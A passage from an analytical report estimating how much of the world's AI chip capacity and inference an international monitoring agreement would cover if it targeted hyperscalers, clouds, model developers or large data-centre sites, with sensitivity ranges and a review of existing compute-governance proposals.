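- **Others run less inference.** If the shares are 70% and 50%, the two parts are 0.497 and 0.145, and coverage is 77%.

The shares of monitored and unmonitored chips that run inference affect coverage only through their ratio, so coverage would stay the same if both doubled. The share of the world's chips that runs inference could be anywhere from 34% to 70%, but that uncertainty affects coverage only if it differs between monitored and unmonitored chips.

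The next table estimates the ratio by splitting the groups used for the 50% world estimate according to who owned the chips. It assumes 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. It counts SpaceXAI's chips as outside the hyperscalers, along with about 0.2 million H100e that OpenAI probably rented from CoreWeave.

| User of the chips | On hyperscalers' chips | On other owners' chips | Inference share |
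|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest developers | 5.3 million | 0.8 million | 40% |
| Recommenders and other internal uses at Google and Meta | 1.6 million | 0 | 75% |
| Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models | 0.4 million | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone else | 4.1 million | 3.8 million | 50% |
| **All chips running** | **11.4 million** | **4.6 million** | |
| **Running inference** | **5.8 million** | **2.2 million** | |

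On these figures, inference uses 51% of the hyperscalers' chips and 48% of everyone else's, and monitoring the five hyperscalers would cover 72% of inference. The correction is small because two effects nearly cancel. Hyperscalers' chips do most of the leading laboratories' research, which lowers their inference share, but they also run Google's and Meta's recommenders, which raises it. Coverage rises to 76% with CoreWeave, 78% with xAI as well, and 84% with the recorded Chinese owners.

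An agreement might not count recommenders as inference. Excluding them reduces the five hyperscalers' coverage from 72% to 67%, because the estimate includes only Google's and Meta's recommenders. ByteDance's recommenders probably run on unmonitored chips, so the true reduction would be smaller.

### The interval and the inputs that matter

The next table changes one input at a time and shows what happens to the 72%.

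| Input | Range | Coverage of the five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference share of chips that hyperscalers don't own | 30–80% | 81–61% |
| Hyperscalers' share of computing power | 66–76% | 67–77% |
| Inference share of smaller customers on hyperscalers' chips | 30–80% | 69–76% |
| Inference share of the five developers | 30–50% | 71–73% |
| Inference share of recommenders at Google and Meta | 50–90% | 71–73% |

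The first input matters most but has the least evidence, because almost none of these owners publish how they use their chips.

The second range allows for chips from makers that Epoch AI doesn't track, which could be up to 10% of the world total. If they were 10%, the hyperscalers' share would fall from 71% to 64% if unmonitored owners held all of these chips, and rise to 74% if hyperscalers held them all. Hyperscalers own some of the untracked chips but not all of them, so both cases are extremes.

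Errors in the number of chips sold matter much less. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Across that interval, the hyperscalers' share ranges only from 70% to 72%, because the TPUs also count toward the world total.

If the five hyperscalers are monitored, monitored inference is 2.6 times unmonitored inference in the middle estimate. The two largest uncertainties are the hyperscalers' share of computing power and how the fraction they use for inference compares with everyone else's. The range for the first changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. A factor of 1.6 is reasonable for the second, because it moves the fraction outside the hyperscalers between 30% and 77% if theirs stays at 51%. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 1.7, which gives a coverage interval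 of 60% to 81% for the five hyperscalers and about 68% to 86% for the seven American companies.

Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the inference shares. The 1.6 is a judgement, so this interval has a weaker basis than the ones Epoch AI calculates by simulation. It may also be too wide, because smaller customers probably use rented chips in much the same way whether they rent from Amazon or from a neocloud. If their inference share were 30% everywhere, coverage would be 77%, and if it were 80% everywhere, coverage would be 67%.

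### Other ways to weight the chips

All of these figures measure chips by 8-bit operations, which understates the capacity of the newest Nvidia systems. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses Epoch AI's inference index instead. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many agents' requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new tokens.

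By that measure, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's capacity in mid-2026, compared with 50% when measured by 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 made up 14%, and all other chips made up the remaining 13%.

The hyperscalers' share is slightly lower on the index, because they own a smaller part of Nvidia's chips than of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that they own around 60% of the computing power of Nvidia chips. If that also holds for Blackwell, and Google owns all the TPUv7s, these chips alone give the five hyperscalers 58% of agentic capacity. Their share would be 67% if they own 70% of the capacity from other chips, and between 64% and 71% if they own between half and all of it. The index relies on modelled performance, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 system reached only about half the modelled output.

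Consumer devices could supply at most 0.4 million H100e, which would reduce the hyperscalers' coverage only from 72% to 70%. Coverage would fall to about 61% if every suitable gaming card served strangers' requests for eight hours a day. Counting every phone and computer at its rated speed would put the hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power at 37% instead of 69%.

### Monitoring hosts, clouds or developers

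An agreement could also monitor the companies that house the chips, rent them out or use them. The table compares these options by share of computing power.

| Monitored party | Share of computing power | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner: five hyperscalers | 71% | Quarterly estimates by company to the end of 2025 |
| Building host: the same five | roughly 43% | A split for data centres of all kinds, not only AI |
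| Cloud operator: four hyperscalers, rented capacity only | at most 47% | Google's statement about its own split |
| Model developer: five largest | 38% | Estimates with intervals for each developer |

Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) reports figures for all data centres from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Hyperscale operators, a wider group than the five companies, control 48% of the world's capacity, and nearly 60% of that is in buildings they own. If the 60% also held for AI chips, the five would house about 43% of the world's AI computing power in their own buildings. Oracle leases nearly all of its buildings, so the other four would need to house more than 60% of their AI computing power in buildings they own to reach 43%.

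A regime based on hosts would need to cover many more companies. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* reports that CoreWeave leased essentially all of its 49 data centres, and that former bitcoin-mining companies own the buildings that many neoclouds use. Joint ownership makes it harder to list the hosts. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have several owners.

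A rule for cloud companies would cover only the chips they rent out. Meta has no cloud division, so removing it lowers the share covered to 59%. About half of Google's capacity serves its cloud business, and removing the other half leaves 47%. Adding CoreWeave raises this to about 51%. The true figures are lower because Amazon and Microsoft also use some of their chips themselves. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear how hyperscalers divide their capacity between customers, internal laboratories and other products.

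**Model developers.** The five largest developers used 38% of the running chips but put only about 40% of those into inference, so they ran about 30% of the world's inference. The range is 25% to 35% if they put between 30% and 50% of their chips into inference. Developers are a much better target for monitoring if an agreement concerns only commercial language models, because about 2.2 million H100e could have served all of those models in early 2026, and the five developers had about 2.4 million running inference at the end of 2025.

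A developer also can't always tell an inspector what is happening on the chips that a cloud company uses to sell its models.

### Monitoring large sites

Another option is to monitor every site above a certain size, regardless of owner. Epoch AI's list of AI data centres has 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, averaging about 160 MW each. The five largest are Colossus 2, the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic, OpenAI's Abilene campus, and two sites owned by Meta and Microsoft. Together they have 4.9 million H100e, or 13% to 15% of the world's running chips. The five largest companies own nearly five times as much.

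All the sites on the list together hold about 45% of the world's capacity, but that share depends more on how many sites have been found than on how concentrated the chips are. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis, put the sites' share at 26% at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI reported 44% in September after adding many sites. Most of the rise must come from the longer list, because the world's chips can't have become that much more concentrated in six months.

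Large sites' share of capacity is growing, though. The same analysis finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months, while the capacity of all chips sold doubles about every nine months. The seven-month figure includes sites planned up to April 2028, some of which may open late.

A site-size threshold works better for training than for inference. A large training run is hard to split across many small sites because it needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Inference is easy to split because each server can answer its own users. One server with eight H200s can hold a model as large as Kimi K2.6, so a company could spread a very large inference business across hundreds of sites that all fall below the threshold. An inspector would also need to decide what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally treats buildings within 10 km of each other as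 one site, whether or not a network connects them.

### A regime without China

If China did not take part in monitoring, the first seven steps of the curve would not change, because all seven companies are American. Coverage would lose the 5 points that the recorded Chinese owners add. The full loss would be larger, since mainland China had about 10% of the world's capacity once smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese makers are included. Coverage could therefore not exceed about 90%, even if every owner outside China took part. China's 15% share in the supercomputer dataset implies a limit of 85%.

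Coverage is higher outside China, where the five hyperscalers owned 78% of the computing power at the end of 2025 and the seven companies owned 86%.

About 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, so American inspectors working only within the country could reach about as much computing power as the five hyperscalers own worldwide.

Leaving out China could reduce coverage of inference more than the middle estimate suggests. If 80% of the chips in mainland China ran inference, instead of the 50% in that estimate, the seven companies' coverage would fall from 78% to 74%. Counting each of China's 1.5 million H20s as a full H100, which is reasonable for some inference because of the H20's memory bandwidth, would lower the seven companies' share of computing power to about 73%. That exaggerates the effect, because the H200s and other chips with fast memory that American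 companies own should then count for more too.

Monitoring chip owners would still cover some Chinese inference. Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad, some of it from Oracle, which could report those customers. Monitoring developers would miss ByteDance entirely unless China cooperated.

Site records are a poor basis for estimating how much inference monitoring would miss if it excluded China. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's earlier list were Chinese, and attributes this to what open sources can verify. Removing those three sites would hardly change the list's coverage, but monitoring without China would also miss the Chinese sites that were never listed.

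### The size of the remainder

At 71% coverage, 29% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 5.8 million, would be unmonitored. Of these, 4.6 million were running, which is 2.7 times as many as the 1.74 million OpenAI was running. The 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet gives a multiple between 2.1 and 3.7.

By the middle estimate, about 2.2 million of the 4.6 million H100e were running inference, which is roughly the capacity needed to serve all the world's commercial language-model tokens in early 2026. The remainder could also do a lot of training, since Epoch AI says 1 million H100e could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

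No single party controls this capacity. CoreWeave, xAI and the recorded Chinese owners owned about 2.5 million H100e of it. Many smaller owners held the other 3.4 million, nearly twice OpenAI's fleet.

As total capacity grows, the unmonitored amount grows too, even if the share covered stays the same. At the end of September 2026, monitoring the hyperscalers would have covered about 69% of capacity and left 13 million H100e unmonitored, more than twice the 5.8 million of nine months earlier. Keeping the unmonitored amount at 5.8 million would have required covering 86% of capacity, a larger share than the seven largest American owners hold together.

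### What monitoring proposals assume

Many proposals rely on computing power being concentrated, but they mean concentration in different places. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, partly because very few companies make advanced chips. Sales data support this argument, as American designers accounted for 97% of the H100e that the five largest designers sold in the last quarter of 2025.

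That makes a register of new chips attractive, because it could work without anyone tracking down the old ones. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, chips sold after the register opened would make up 60% of the stock after one year and 84% after two. Even if the register missed a tenth of new sales, it would cover about three-quarters of the stock after two years. Inspections would still be needed to show that chips stayed with their registered owners, since smugglers often obtain chips through legitimate buyers.

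*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of their customers, verify what they do and act against violations. This would work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their chips, but much less well for Google and Meta, whose laboratories use the companies' own hardware. The capacity that the four large clouds rent out is at most 47% of the world total. A rule the US government proposed in January 2024 would have covered even less, because it applied only to clouds' foreign customers.

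President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Counted in 8-bit operations, that threshold equals about 50,000 H100e, or roughly 50 MW of current chips. Most sites on Epoch AI's list exceed it. A similar rule for inference would therefore cover about 45% of the world's capacity, or somewhat more if companies reported large sites that the list misses.

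Two other proposals are meant to cover almost every chip instead. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could check large training runs. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and governments would track sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. Smugglers brought hundreds of thousands of H100e into China, which shows how hard it is to track sales.

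A draft international agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher et al., 2025) would put every cluster larger than 16 H100e in a monitored facility. Two servers with eight H100s each reach that limit, and a single GB200 rack has eleven times that capacity. The proposal would cover nearly all data-centre capacity, but inspectors would have to find thousands of owners who appear in no public record. Dell alone has more than 7,500 customers for its AI systems.

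### Is this coverage enough?

Coverage of 72% is probably enough for an agreement that limits what the leading developers do at scale, such as how much computing power they use to run their models. The seven American owners hold nearly all the chips that the five largest developers use, so coverage of those developers is close to complete.

Large developers would also find it difficult to move to unmonitored chips. OpenAI was running inference on a little under 0.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. The 15 largest neoclouds after CoreWeave had less than that combined, and they already had customers. A developer that tried to take over most of their capacity would push up rental prices and leave a record in many contracts. Unmonitored capacity is large in total, but a violator would have to get it from dozens of sellers without anyone reporting it.

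Sampling can work well on the monitored chips. If a forbidden activity used 100,000 of the hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e (0.7%), checking about 430 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip involved, provided that inspectors recognised the activity when they saw it. That would be hard for inference, which leaves far fewer traces than a training run that lasts for weeks.

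Monitoring the largest providers would not be enough if a violation needed only a small amount of hardware. In tests that Nvidia promoted, each GB300 GPU supported 57.5 coding agents. At that rate, 1,000 agents would need about 18 GPUs, a quarter of a rack. The strongest open-weight models are about four months behind the closed ones. An agreement to stop people from running a dangerous model whose weights were public or stolen would need to cover almost every rack in the world.

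Violators also choose where to run their models. Someone who knows which companies report to inspectors will rent from one that doesn't, and inspectors would have no access to the chips they use. Coverage of 72% would give inspectors a 72% chance of access only if violators picked chips at random. Monitoring could also increase the unmonitored share by driving customers to smaller clouds. Even without a monitoring agreement, Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscale category were already growing faster than its sales within it in 2026.

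Monitoring five companies would also take more work than one might expect. Synergy counts about 1,360 large data centres run by hyperscale operators. Many contain few or no AI chips, but inspectors would have to visit them or find some other way to confirm that.
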